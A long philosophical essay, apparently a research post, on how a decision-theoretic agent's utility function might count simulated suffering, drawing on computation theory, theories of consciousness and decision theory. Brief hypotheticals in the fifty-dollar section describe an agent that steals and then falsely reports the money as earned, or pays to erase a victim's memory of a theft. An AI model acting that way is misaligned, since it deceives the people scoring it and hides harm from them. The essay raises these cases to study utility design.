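The simplest rule is to choose one machine, such as the C++ abstract machine or a particular Turing machine, and define a program's history as the steps that machine takes to run it. If the machine's rules fully determine each step, every program without randomness has one history. A translation into another language is a different program.

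The drawback is that the choice of machine is arbitrary. This matters less for outputs, because of what Schmidhuber calls the compiler theorem. For any two universal machines (machines that can run any program), there is a fixed piece of code that, when added to the front of any program for the first machine, makes the second produce the same output. The probabilities that the two machines' universal priors give a string therefore differ by at most a constant factor. But the translated program may go through quite different states, so the theorem gives no similar guarantee about painful steps.

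Even a constant factor can be large. Kosoy estimates in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that replacing the code her utility function uses to decode bit sequences changes probabilities by a factor of up to about 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that converts one code into the other. If K is 100, that is about 10^30. A commenter observed that a similar factor is usually acceptable in prediction, because it causes at most K errors. An agent cannot get evidence about its utilities in the same way, so nothing would correct them.

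Pruss (2018) considers a similar restriction in the philosophy of mind. If thought is computation and any mapping from physical states to computations is allowed, every physical system thinks infinitely many thoughts. The only promising restriction Pruss knew of was to start by describing physical systems in a truly fundamental language. Physics may have such a language, but a program as a mathematical object has no obvious equivalent, so a UDT agent's designer would have to choose a reference machine as part of the utility function.

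### Valuing what equivalent processes share

A designer could instead decide which differences between histories should not matter, and let utility depend only on the other differences. This requires a definition of equivalent histories that is stricter than having the same output but looser than having the same states.

Bisimulation is one such notion. Two processes are bisimilar if each can match any step the other takes with a step of the same kind, and can keep doing so from the states they reach.

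Suppose two drinks machines each take a coin and then serve tea or coffee. The first picks the drink at random as it takes the coin, while the second lets the customer choose afterwards. Both machines can produce the same sequences, a coin then tea or a coin then coffee. Computer scientists call such processes trace equivalent, where a trace is a list of actions rather than a full record of states. But the machines are not bisimilar, because once the first has taken a coin and settled on tea, it can't serve coffee, whereas the second still can after taking a coin. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems* shows the same pattern with abstract actions and reports that theorists usually consider trace equivalence too coarse.

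Once the agent has chosen, W has no branches like these, so whether it is equivalent to another program depends on which steps have labels. A weaker form of bisimulation ignores unlabelled steps, so one process can take any number of them while the other waits. If only the final return has a label, W and its optimised version are equivalent, and the agent cannot prefer one to the other. If each change in the simulated mind also has the label "pain", they are not equivalent. An interpreter running W is equivalent to W, because its bookkeeping steps have no labels. The faster machine is also equivalent, if the labels mark changes in the mind rather than steps of the machine.

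Somebody worried about the mind would want these verdicts, but the verdicts depend mostly on the labels. To assign the labels, the designer must already know which steps are painful and which entries in the interpreter's table represent a mind.

Whether two programs are equivalent may also depend on what they would have done in other circumstances. In Standish's example, one program computes "x or y" and another computes "x and y". If x and y are both true, both programs store "true" and have the same states, but they would have differed if only x had been true. A utility function that depends only on the stored values gives the two runs the same utility. To distinguish them, the history would also have to include the instructions.

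### Valuing whatever is easy to decode

Kosoy's scheme needs no labels, because a Game of Life pattern counts for more if a simpler program can extract it.

Kosoy compares three ways to encode a Game of Life history as bits, to show that the designer's choice of code matters less than one might expect. In the first, 0 is an empty cell and 1 is a full one. The second reverses this. In the third, a cell's state depends on whether the number of 1s up to that point is odd or even. The same history becomes a very different bit sequence under each code, but an agent inside the game has a similar effect on the number of gliders under all three.

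A preference about simulated pain could work the same way. A short program could extract the mind's states from a direct run of W, from an interpreter, or from the dovetailer's memory, but not from the optimised program, which doesn't contain them. But the weights can produce strange results. If extracting the states from an interpreter takes 20 more bits than extracting them from a direct run, the pain in the interpreter counts about a millionth as much.

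Kosoy sees a slight resemblance between her approach and Greg Egan's dust theory, the idea that almost any process contains every mind under some decoding. Her agent also gives some importance to every decoding of the universe, but very little to complicated ones. Suppose a cloud of dust encodes Fred's thoughts only under a table that assigns a meaning to each speck at each moment. The table has to contain all of the thoughts, so the dust contributes nothing, and the agent has little reason to rearrange it.

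A commenter on Kosoy's post pointed out that random noise could also pass for a Game of Life history. The commenter preferred letting programs that predict the universe call a Game of Life simulator, then seeing where the best predictors used it. But a predictor might use its own simulator instead, and the commenter thought the available ways to discourage this had serious flaws.

The website Reducing Suffering applies a similar idea to physical systems. A machine's operations don't determine their own meaning. Suppose a machine takes 0001 and 0001 and returns 0010. It might be adding 1 and 1. If one reads the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4. If 0 means 1 and 1 means 0, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. The site proposes assigning a moral value to the computation under each reading and averaging the values, with more weight on simpler readings.

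This strongly favours simple computations. Any process counts as a machine with two states if one calls everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Suppose this interpretation takes 20 bits to specify, and interpreting a computer as a simulation of Fred takes 10,020. Fred would then have to matter 2^10,000 times as much as the two-state machine to contribute equally to the average. Reducing Suffering suggests that simple computations might have too little value to dominate the average, but also considers accepting that they do.

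### Does a rock run every program?

If any way of interpreting an object's physical states as computational steps counts, the object can be said to have any execution history. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

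Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Suppose somebody divides five minutes of a rock's existence into five one-minute states, and lets the first stand for the start of the counting-down program, with a total of 0, and the others for totals of 4, 7, 9 and 10. The rock has then gone through the program's history. If the states stand for different totals, it can have gone through the counting-up program's history instead. If an automaton returns to an earlier state, several states of the rock can stand for that state.

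Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches only a single run of the automaton, while an implementation has to be reliable. Whenever the rock is in a state that stands for a total of 7, it must move to one that stands for a total of 9, even if conditions around it were slightly different. It also needs states that stand for the automaton states this run never reaches, with the correct transitions between them.

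This reply does not help somebody who values only histories, because a history is the record of a single run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) makes this weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite time. On that claim, a rock would implement the history of Fred's miserable week. Anyone who wants to find histories in physical objects therefore needs a further condition, such as Chalmers's reliability or Kosoy's simplicity.

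Chalmers then shows that reliability alone is easy to achieve. Suppose an object contains a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays at its setting. The object implements every automaton that takes no input, since the dial's other settings can stand for the parts of the automaton that the run doesn't reach. If the object also records all its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, suppose one machine always returns 0, and another works out whether its input is prime and then returns 0 regardless. With a dial and an input record, the first machine counts as implementing the second.

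Chalmers found this counterintuitive and blamed the definition of an automaton, which treats each state as a single unit. He replaced it with a definition in which a state has many components. Each component must occupy its own region of the physical system, and every combination of component values must lead to the correct next state. Putnam's trick then works only if each component records all of the others at every step. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as long after 100 steps, which is too long for any actual rock to hold.

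An enormous system could still pass the test, which Chalmers found troubling even though it was only a logical possibility. The problem is more pressing for an agent with preferences about all programs, because some programs simulate worlds large enough to contain such a system. Chalmers also admitted that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move a value around and use pointers to find it. He suggested that such a computer implements a more complex automaton, which has a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one. Finding W inside an interpreter would require a similar relation.

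Reducing Suffering doubts that what a program would have done should matter so much. It imagines taking a conscious program that runs on a known input, writing the input's values into the code, and deleting the branches that the program never reaches. The pruned program does roughly the same things on that input, but by Chalmers's standard it is less conscious. If the program were in pain, an agent using this standard could reduce the pain just by deleting unused code.

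### The evaluator's author has the same choice

A designer who uses a returned number has to decide which steps count as the history when writing the evaluator. If `record` runs W as written, V returns 0 when the agent returns 1. If `record` runs the optimised version, V returns 10 and the agent's choice changes. `painful_steps` also needs a reference machine, a set of labels or a decoding method.

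Once the designer has finished V, the number it returns does not depend on how anyone runs it. A correct compiler can change V's steps but must preserve that number, and it might even work out how many steps are painful from W's code without simulating any of them. The designer of a history scheme can get the same stability by including a fixed definition of histories in U, so stability is not a reason to prefer a returned number.

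Only an agent that doesn't care about steps can avoid choosing which ones count as the history. Avoiding that choice is a poor reason to ignore steps, because the agent would then treat the prime-testing machine and the machine that only returns 0 as the same. It would also still need a convention for reading outputs, for example to decide whether 0010 means 2, 4 or 13.

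## Whether simulated suffering lies in the process or the result

A utility function can make an agent avoid simulated suffering only if it accounts for whatever suffering depends on. Some philosophers think suffering depends on the steps a mind goes through, and others think it depends on how the mind responds to its surroundings. Many computational theories also include what the mind would have done if events had gone differently. Designers who accept different views may therefore need different utility functions.

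### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that inner processing matters. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a team listing every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and a simple machine that stores the list. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a string that begins with it and types the string's second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds a string that begins with all three sentences so far and types the fourth.

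Block's machine can hold a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever the other person says, by looking up its replies in a list. Block still credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The list would be far too long to store, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 3,000 words typed in the hour give 10^12,000 possible strings. But UDT treats programs as mathematical objects, so this one can still be on an agent's list of programs.

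Block's argument concerns intelligence. He thought philosophers had already refuted the view that behaviour is enough for pain. Hilary Putnam had described perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and one can also imagine people who show every sign of pain but feel none. A lookup machine could be like those people. If its list contained everything Fred might say during his miserable week, it would complain convincingly, but its execution history would consist of searches through a list. A utility function on execution histories can penalise the detailed simulation of Fred and ignore the lookup machine, while one that takes only the conversation as input has to treat them alike.

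A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, the example gives no reason to examine those processes. The reply doesn't address pain, though, since Putnam's actors are a separate argument.

Block claimed only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence. He could not say what kind intelligence requires, and thought he didn't have to. Martians who behaved as we do might process information quite differently and still be intelligent. Similarly, a designer can exclude lookup machines from the penalty without a complete theory of which processes suffer.

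If the programmers simulated Fred to work out his replies, an agent that examined only the lookup machine would miss the painful steps. It would also miss them if a compiler ran the simulation in advance and the agent examined only the compiled program.

### Networks with the same behaviour

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a property of a system's causal structure. Its measure, φ, is roughly how much of the parts' power to affect one another is lost when one cuts the system at its weakest point. A feed-forward network, in which signals never return to an earlier layer, has a φ of zero. *Consciousness* (2014), which defends the theory, accepts that a feed-forward network that copied a human brain's behaviour for a limited time would be a "perfect" zombie, indistinguishable from us from the outside but with no experience.

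Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used this consequence to argue against IIT in *The unfolding argument*. For any network with feedback loops, one can build a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by making a separate copy of each part for each moment. An experiment that relies on what a subject says or does will give the same result for both networks. If we believe the feed-forward network's report of an experience, IIT is false, and if we don't, no experiment of this kind can support IIT. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this type are "either false or outside the realm of science".

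*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input when they respond. One has four noisy units connected in loops and a φ of 0.28 bits, and the other is a feed-forward chain with a φ of 0. Setting the inputs and reading the outputs can't tell them apart, no matter how many trials are run. But recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four.

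The unfolding argument depends on restricting the evidence to behaviour. Lifting that restriction answers only part of the argument, since a recording can show which network is inside a box but not which network feels anything. To connect structure to experience, an experimenter needs a case where both are known, but our evidence about other people's experiences comes largely from their reports.

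Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that consciousness as IIT describes it has no effect on anything measurable, including reports. We would then have no reason to trust reports of experience, yet IIT takes its axioms from those reports. Another reply, *When philosophical nuance matters*, observes that IIT allows non-biological systems to be conscious if they have the right abstract structure. On this reading, the theory's critics describe a system's function too coarsely, and a finer description would include the loops.

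The argument doesn't establish that suffering lies in the output. A UDT agent could still have preferences about structure, since it can have both networks' code and doesn't need an experiment to tell them apart. The difficulty is for the designer, who has to decide whether the difference matters.

A designer who is unsure whether a computation's steps involve suffering can include that uncertainty in the utility function. In program W, the agent gets 10 for returning 1, which takes 1,000 possibly painful steps, or 9 for returning 2, which takes none. If the penalty for suffering is 0.01 per step and the designer assigns probability p to the steps involving suffering, returning 1 is worth 10 − 10p. The agent should therefore return 2 if p is above 0.1. For example, if the designer is 85% sure that the steps involve no suffering, returning 1 is worth 8.5, and the agent should still return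 2.

A designer who accepts IIT needs more than an execution history, because calculating φ for a four-unit network requires the probabilities of what it would do next from each of its 16 possible states, including states it never enters. φ can also change abruptly. In one network from He et al., an arbitrarily small fall in one unit's reliability reduces φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33, so a penalty proportional to φ would fall by about 70%.

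Applying IIT also requires choosing which system to measure. Some of its defenders argue that an ordinary computer can simulate a system perfectly without sharing its consciousness, because the computer's chips have a different causal structure. On that view, the utility function would have to depend on the causal structure of the computer's circuits rather than on Fred's simulated states. Evaluating it would involve locating the computer in the history of a program that runs our physics, then working out that structure.

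### What the system would have done

Suppose one program starts with 1 and doubles it three times, while another writes 1, 2, 4 and 8 in turn from a list in its code. If a state is just the number in memory, the two programs have the same output and the same history. The difference appears only if something interferes. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the doubling program continues with 6 and 12, while the other continues with 4 and 8.

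A similar pair of programs could produce Fred's week. One computes each of Fred's states from the one before, and the other plays back a recording of them. Many people who think that minds are computations would say that only the first could involve suffering, because in the second no state of Fred leads to the next. Chalmers requires a system's states to depend on each other in this way before it counts as running a program, since otherwise a rock would count as running every program.

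Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) uses an awkward consequence of this requirement to argue against computational theories of mind. It imagines a machine called Olympia that does very little on one particular input. Adding machinery that would take over if the input were different lets Olympia carry out the whole of a supposedly conscious program. The mailing-list summary *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* describes this extra machinery as "silent and inactive" during the actual run. If the requirement is correct, connecting the machinery makes Olympia conscious and disconnecting it makes her unconscious. That is impossible if consciousness depends only on the physical activity taking place.

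Giving up any one of the assumptions avoids the problem. Maudlin concluded that a computational theory of consciousness cannot work. *Conscious Computations* replies that he misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, allow a mind to depend on what its parts would do in other circumstances, but only if those parts are also active in the actual run.

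They illustrate it with a machine that stores two bits, x and y, and outputs x. At each step, the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1. Each bit has its own register, which the machine reads and rewrites at every step. Kanai and Ma compare this machine with three imitations:

| System | Same output on one given input | Same output on every input | Same response to changes inside |
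|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfolded circuit | Yes | Yes, up to a time limit | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recording | Yes | No | No |

Holding the original machine's y register at 0 makes x 0 from the next step onwards. The unfolded circuit has a separate part for y at each step, so getting the same effect would require holding all of these parts at 0. The lookup table may have no part that corresponds to y.

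In earlier work, Kanai and Ma identified a mind's state with the outputs it would go on to give under every possible series of inputs. By that definition, the original machine, the unfolded circuit and the lookup table counted as the same. They now consider the definition incomplete because a theory of consciousness may depend on internal parts, but they leave open whether the parts in their example would matter.

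Even if only behaviour counts, a single output is not enough. A program that takes no input returns a single value, which corresponds to the table's first column. To cover the second column, an agent that values outputs would need to list a separate program for each series of inputs.

Preferences about the third column depend on the program's code, since a single history records only what happened. UDT1 can still express them, because the designer lists the programs by name and U takes their histories in the same order. If P1 computes Fred's states and P2 plays the recording, U can penalize the first history but not the second, even if the two are identical.

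The author of an evaluator program also has the code and could make the evaluator restart W from altered states to see what happens. Slepnev's agent that tries to make a string more probable cannot express the preference this way, because the string's probability doesn't show which programs contributed to it.

### States computed at intervals

In Anthony Aguirre's story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn wants a man to suffer over and over, and believes that simulating his suffering is as good as making him suffer. The djinn first simulates the man's quantum state step by step, which is exhausting. It then finds a shortcut. Any quantum state is a sum of states with definite energies, and each term changes in a simple way over time. After one enormous calculation to find the terms, the djinn can compute the man's state at any moment without computing the earlier states.

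The adding programs allow a similar shortcut. When a program counts up, its total after k steps is k(k + 1)/2, so one can find that the total after three steps is 6 without first computing the earlier totals, 1 and 3.

The djinn has to decide how many moments to compute. It wonders whether the man would suffer a tenth as much if it computed only a tenth of them, and whether one moment in which he remembers suffering would be enough. It also wonders whether the suffering begins with the enormous calculation or earlier, when it chooses the starting state and the equation. In that case, merely imagining a slightly different starting state might create a very happy man, which the djinn wants to avoid.

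A utility function that subtracts value for each painful state in the djinn's history would give a tenth of the penalty for a tenth of the moments. If the function also requires the states to lead to one another, the penalty might be zero, because the djinn computes each state directly from the list of terms, so altering the man's state at noon would not change his state at one o'clock. An agent that values only outputs, and has a program on its list for each moment, treats the shortcut and the slow simulation alike, since both return the same states.

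These verdicts differ widely, and each seems wrong from some point of view. The first makes suffering depend on how often the djinn samples it, and the second excuses the djinn because it used better mathematics. The third may condemn the djinn for a shortcut that never produces a continuous experience.

### Encrypted minds

Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone with the key can decrypt the result and get the answer that an ordinary computation would have given. To everyone else, the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings. In the talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker, in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and somebody hides the only key in another galaxy.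 The question is whether the computer produces your consciousness.

If ordinary simulations are conscious, there is a simple argument that an encrypted simulation is conscious too, even when no key exists. With the key next to the computer, encryption is only another layer between the program and the machine, much like an interpreter. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't make any difference, and neither should each further centimetre. Destroying a key that is already light years away shouldn't have an immediate effect on the computer either. Somebody could reject the first step, but would then have to explain why encryption matters if other kinds of translation don't.

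A history scheme can represent this conclusion. If a world program encrypts Fred's mind and later deletes the key, its history still includes the key, just as `record` keeps what `erase()` removes from memory, and U can use the key to decode the later states. If the program starts with encrypted data, U could be defined by a search through all possible keys. That definition is mathematically legitimate, but the agent may have no practical way to work out whether its choice hurts anybody.

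A search through all keys may also find more than one mind. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use a simplified scheme in which the same encrypted data has different meanings under different keys. As a toy version, suppose that decrypting a number means dividing it by the key and taking the remainder. Then 17 stands for 2 if the key is 5, and for 3 if the key is 7. Adding 1 gives 18, which stands for 3 under the first key and 4 under the second, so a single addition has computed both 2 + 1 and 3 + 1.

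A single encrypted run could simulate a person hearing the question "What is your name?" under one key and the same person watching a cat play with yarn under another. Wegloop and Vach argue that if the same behaviour always meant the same experience, this run would have to be both experiences, which they consider a contradiction. They conclude that no program can reproduce a particular person's experience.

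One could avoid the contradiction by accepting that the run contains both experiences. They consider this, but object that ordinary physical processes would then contain a huge number of experiences, as in the rock argument. Their scheme is not secure. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* argued that known secure schemes need a public key, which anyone may see, to perform more than a small number of operations. Otherwise a computer could run an astronomical number of simulations with the computation needed for one, by starting from arbitrary data, with each possible key standing for a different history.

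Another comment in the thread suggests that an encrypted mind is conscious, but that its weight falls exponentially with the length of the key. This is close to Kosoy's proposal to value whatever is easy to decode. It limits the number of possible readings, but it would also let people easily make suffering count for almost nothing by encrypting it. With a 128-bit key that nobody can find, Fred's pain would count about 3 × 10^38 times less than if he were unencrypted. If a short program could find the key somewhere in the world, most of the weight would return, so destroying the key would make his pain matter less. A designer who finds that unacceptable has a reason not to weight suffering by how hard it is to decode.

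### Repeated and reversed runs

Suppose a computer simulates Fred's miserable week twice, identically. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. Kanai and Ma also count two systems with the same organisation as two instances, just as two similar brains are not one person. But in Kosoy and Appel's theory, the loss depends on which computations the universe runs, so an exact copy does not by itself add to the loss.

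The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent must either run one painful simulation for 1,500 steps or run a different one twice, for 1,000 steps each time. The first option is better if repeated runs count separately, because it has 1,500 painful steps rather than 2,000, but the second is better if they count once, because only 1,000 of its steps count.

Counting exact copies only once is odd because a tiny change might make the whole week count again. If a simulated Fred hears one extra word during the second run, that run is no longer an exact copy. Counting every run is also puzzling. Aaronson asks about a computer that runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote, purely to guard against errors. If each run counts, this error check triples the suffering.

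U can follow either rule, because it can examine a program's entire history. An evaluator program can do the same before returning its number. An agent that values only outputs can't apply the first rule to runs within a program, because it can't tell from an output how many times the program ran the simulation.

Counting copies once across several programs requires non-separable preferences, because pain in P2 then matters only if the same pain doesn't occur in P1.

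A program can also contain minds at several levels. Reducing Suffering describes a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate a brain by sending each other telephone messages. The brain might be happy and relaxed while the citizens are exhausted and miserable. A utility function defined only on the brain's states would leave out the citizens' misery. Kanai and Ma allow a system to be conscious at more than one level at once, whereas IIT allows only one, so the two theories could give different counts of the minds in this system.

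Aaronson raises a different problem with reversible computers, which can run a simulation backwards until they return to their starting state. He asks whether a computer that simulates torture and then reverses the simulation has "untortured" the victim. In W, a reversal after the 1,000 painful steps would add the same painful states to the history again in the opposite order. `painful_steps` would then count 2,000 of them, although nothing of the simulation would remain at the end.

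Aaronson explores the idea that consciousness requires irreversible effects on the physical world. On this view, neither the torture nor its reversal would involve any experience. A lookup table on an ordinary computer would not be conscious either, and an encrypted brain probably would not be. He presents this as speculation and accepts that one might in principle have to look billions of years ahead to learn whether an effect is irreversible.

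A utility function over the whole history of a physics program could include such a condition, but one that scored each moment separately could not. A commenter objected that a random event after the simulation could determine whether the computer reversed it. Whether the simulated person had been conscious would then depend on something that hadn't happened yet.

### Pain the agent can prevent

In UDT, an agent can decide only what happens in programs that depend on it, not whether a program exists. By returning 2, it makes W's history painless. The program `suffer(1000)` still exists mathematically, and because it never calls the agent, its history contains 1,000 painful steps whatever the agent does.

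The djinn's last worry was that a mind might suffer as soon as somebody chose the equations, before any calculation. Aaronson raises the same possibility by asking why a simulation has to run at all, and why we don't worry about the descriptions of our lives that the digits of π presumably contain. Most people reply that a program must run on something physical. The choice in W makes sense under UDT even without that reply, because the agent's two options lead to different histories of W whatever the status of `suffer(1000)`.

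However, this works only if the pain in W adds to the pain the agent already counts. Suppose an agent's list includes every program, and its utility function counts each distinct painful experience once, no matter how many programs contain it. Since `suffer(1000)` is on the list, its pain already counts. Returning 1 in W adds no further pain to the count, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. The same holds for any painful computation that some other program carries out anyway.

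A designer can escape this by giving each program a weight and adding up the pain in all of them. Repeated experiences then count more than once, at least when they occur in different programs. Another option is to count only the computations that the physical universe runs, as Kosoy and Appel do. The agent can then have a reason to prevent suffering even if copies count once, because our universe might not run `suffer(1000)` unless the agent's choice leads to it. But the designer can't count copies once across a list of all programs and still expect the agent to care about W.

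### Pain caused by evaluating pain

An agent that wants to know how much pain an option involves might find out by simulating it, and so cause the kind of harm Yudkowsky worried about. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that regulation may have to cover such harm even when it happens only in an AI's private thoughts. A careful agent could cause it without meaning to be cruel, just by thinking through an option it then rejects.

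If suffering depends on the process, running the evaluator V can cause as much suffering as running W. Writing V down doesn't cause that suffering, and an agent can reason about V without running it.

UDT1 doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because Dai left open how the agent estimates what programs would do. Suppose the agent simulates them, and before choosing in W it runs `suffer(1000)` to see what returning 1 would involve. Even if it then returns 2, W's history includes that run of `suffer(1000)`, because W calls the agent.

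If an agent simulates suffering while deciding, its utility function may well count that as bad, but this won't affect its choice. The simulation happens before the agent returns its choice, so it appears in the history of the world program W whichever option it chooses and lowers the utility of each equally. An agent that hated simulated pain could therefore cause some every time it made a decision. Dai's UDT2 can take the harm into account, because the agent chooses which program to become and how long to think. But the agent also has to avoid detailed simulations while making that choice.

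An agent can sometimes avoid this problem with a proof. Suppose each iteration of the loop `suffer(n)` adds exactly one painful step. The agent can prove this and conclude by induction that `suffer(n)` has n painful steps. The proof is about as short for a million steps as for a thousand, and it doesn't describe the mind's state at, say, step 617. The agent can then work out what V returns for each action, and return 2.

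Other proofs are simulations in a different notation. If the agent proves what happens by writing down the mind's first state, deriving the second from it, and so on, each state leads to the next just as it does in an interpreter. Anyone who thinks an interpreted mind suffers should worry about this proof too. Checking a finished proof seems less serious, because the states are already on the page. But the checker may still have to apply the program's rules at every step, so checking is not obviously the same as playing a recording.

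Slepnev's first agent also has to search for its proofs, and some of the candidate proofs will describe painful histories in detail. The search doesn't derive one painful state from another, so it seems closer to the recording than to the simulation. However, a utility function that counted every description of a painful state would penalise it heavily. An agent with a halting oracle doesn't need this search.

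Whether short proofs exist depends on the program. The loop in `suffer` does the same thing each time, but Fred's misery on Thursday may depend on everything that happened to him earlier in the week. There may be no way to prove exactly how miserable he is without following the week in detail.

An agent can often choose between actions without an exact answer. In W, returning 2 is better if there are more than 100 painful steps, so a proof that traced the simulation could stop at the 101st. An agent that uses probabilities might not need to trace any steps. If it sees from the code that W is at least 20% likely to carry out the full 1,000 painful steps, returning 1 is worth at most 8, and it can return 2 immediately. It may sometimes give up a point to avoid pain that would never have occurred, but it causes no pain in making the decision.

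## Caring about how a result was reached

An agent can object to how a result was reached even if nobody suffered in the process. People care whether someone earned their money or stole it, and whether voters chose a law or a general imposed it. The two simulated trials that both returned "guilty" raised this kind of concern, because only one of them went through the evidence.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Sen (1997) argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is how things end up, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host puts them in the one very comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it. Since the guest ends up in the same chair either way, their preference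 is about comprehensive outcomes.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they want. Someone plugged into it would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, partly because we want to do these things, not just have the experience of doing them.

Suppose one world program simulates a novelist at work, and another simulates a person in a tank who has exactly the same thoughts. A utility function that takes only the person's mental states as input must treat the two programs alike. Their full execution histories differ, because only the first contains a novel. Nozick's preference therefore depends on the execution history, but not on the part of it that matters for suffering.

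### Fifty dollars

Suppose an agent can either earn $50 by playing the piano for Ann or steal the money from her:

```
def wallet():
    agent_money, ann_money = 0, 50
    if agent() == 1:
        for hour in range(5):
            play_piano()
            agent_money += 10
            ann_money -= 10
    else:
        agent_money += 50
        ann_money -= 50
    return agent_money
```

The program returns 50 whatever the agent does, and Ann always ends up with nothing. If `play_piano` leaves nothing in memory, the final state is also the same either way, so no utility function on final states can favour either action. A utility function on histories can subtract 30 if the agent takes money without playing. Earning the money is then worth 50 and stealing it is worth 20, so the agent returns 1.

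In a more realistic world, a theft would leave traces, such as Ann's memory of it. A utility function on final states could penalise the traces, but the agent would then have a reason to remove them. Suppose the agent has stolen the $50 and can pay $5 to make Ann forget. Paying raises its utility from 20 to 45 if there is a penalty of 30 for the memory, but lowers it from 20 to 15 if the same penalty is for the theft itself.

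However, a history contains only what the program represents. If Ann gave the agent $50, her balance would change exactly as it does in the theft. A designer who wants U to distinguish a theft from a gift has to write a program that represents whether Ann agreed.

Preferences about voting can depend on more than a program's execution history. Suppose one program counts three votes and enacts a law if it has a majority, while another counts the votes and enacts the law regardless. If all three people vote for the law, both programs may go through the same states. Someone who thinks that only the first program is democratic cares about what would have happened if people had voted differently. As with the recording of Fred's week, U can express this preference only because its designer knows which program each history belongs to.

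### Writing the path into the result

Someone who thinks that only results matter can reply that the result of `wallet()` is "50, earned" or "50, stolen", not just 50. If the program sets a variable `stolen` to 1 when the agent takes the money without playing, it can return `agent_money - 30 * stolen`, and an agent that values only the returned number will play the piano. An evaluator program can likewise turn any computable score on halting histories into a returned number.

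The label is reliable only if the code that sets it checks what the agent did to get the money. If the program just asked the agent how it got the money and returned the answer, the agent could steal the money and answer "earned".

Decision theorists often defend the axioms of their theory by redescribing outcomes. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses Sen's example of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium ones. This violates a basic condition of consistent choice, under which someone who picks the medium slice from all three should still pick it when the large one is gone. The violation disappears if one describes the options as "the largest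 slice", "the second-largest slice" and so on.

They also consider the Allais paradox, in which many people find the following two choices reasonable:

- They prefer a certain 100 million francs to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- They prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million.

No assignment of utilities to the three amounts alone can produce both preferences. But someone who refuses a certain fortune and then gets nothing may regret it, which makes that outcome worse than just getting nothing. Suppose 500 million is worth 150, 100 million is worth 100, nothing is worth 0, and nothing with regret is worth −1,000. In the first choice, the certain money is worth 100 and the gamble is worth 15 + 89 − 10 = 94. In the second, the 10% chance of 500 million is worth 15 and the 11% chance of 100 million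 is worth 11. Both preferences now maximise expected utility.

Baccelli and Mongin object that this account is incomplete. A regretful person who took the certain money might also regret it if they learned that the gamble would have paid 500 million. Whether expected utility still gives both preferences depends on how strong these regrets are. They also object that the redescription avoids violating the axiom only by making it inapplicable, because the axiom covers options that share an outcome and the redescribed options no longer do.

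### The charge of emptiness

If one may always redescribe the outcomes, it is unclear what the axioms rule out. The philosopher John Broome called this the emptiness problem. Broome's example, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail, is a man named Maurice who makes these choices:

- He stays at home rather than go to Rome.
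- He goes to Rome rather than go mountaineering.
- He goes mountaineering rather than stay at home.

His preferences seem to go round in a circle, which most decision theorists consider irrational. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore has four outcomes to rank, and a utility function can represent his choices:

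| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| At home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| In Rome | 3 |
| In the mountains | 2 |
| At home, having turned down the mountains | 1 |

The reply seems reasonable for cowardice, but the same kind of redescription would excuse any cyclic preferences. Dai's scheme doesn't even require redescribing the outcomes, because a program that offers Maurice Rome and one that offers him the mountains already have different histories when he stays at home.

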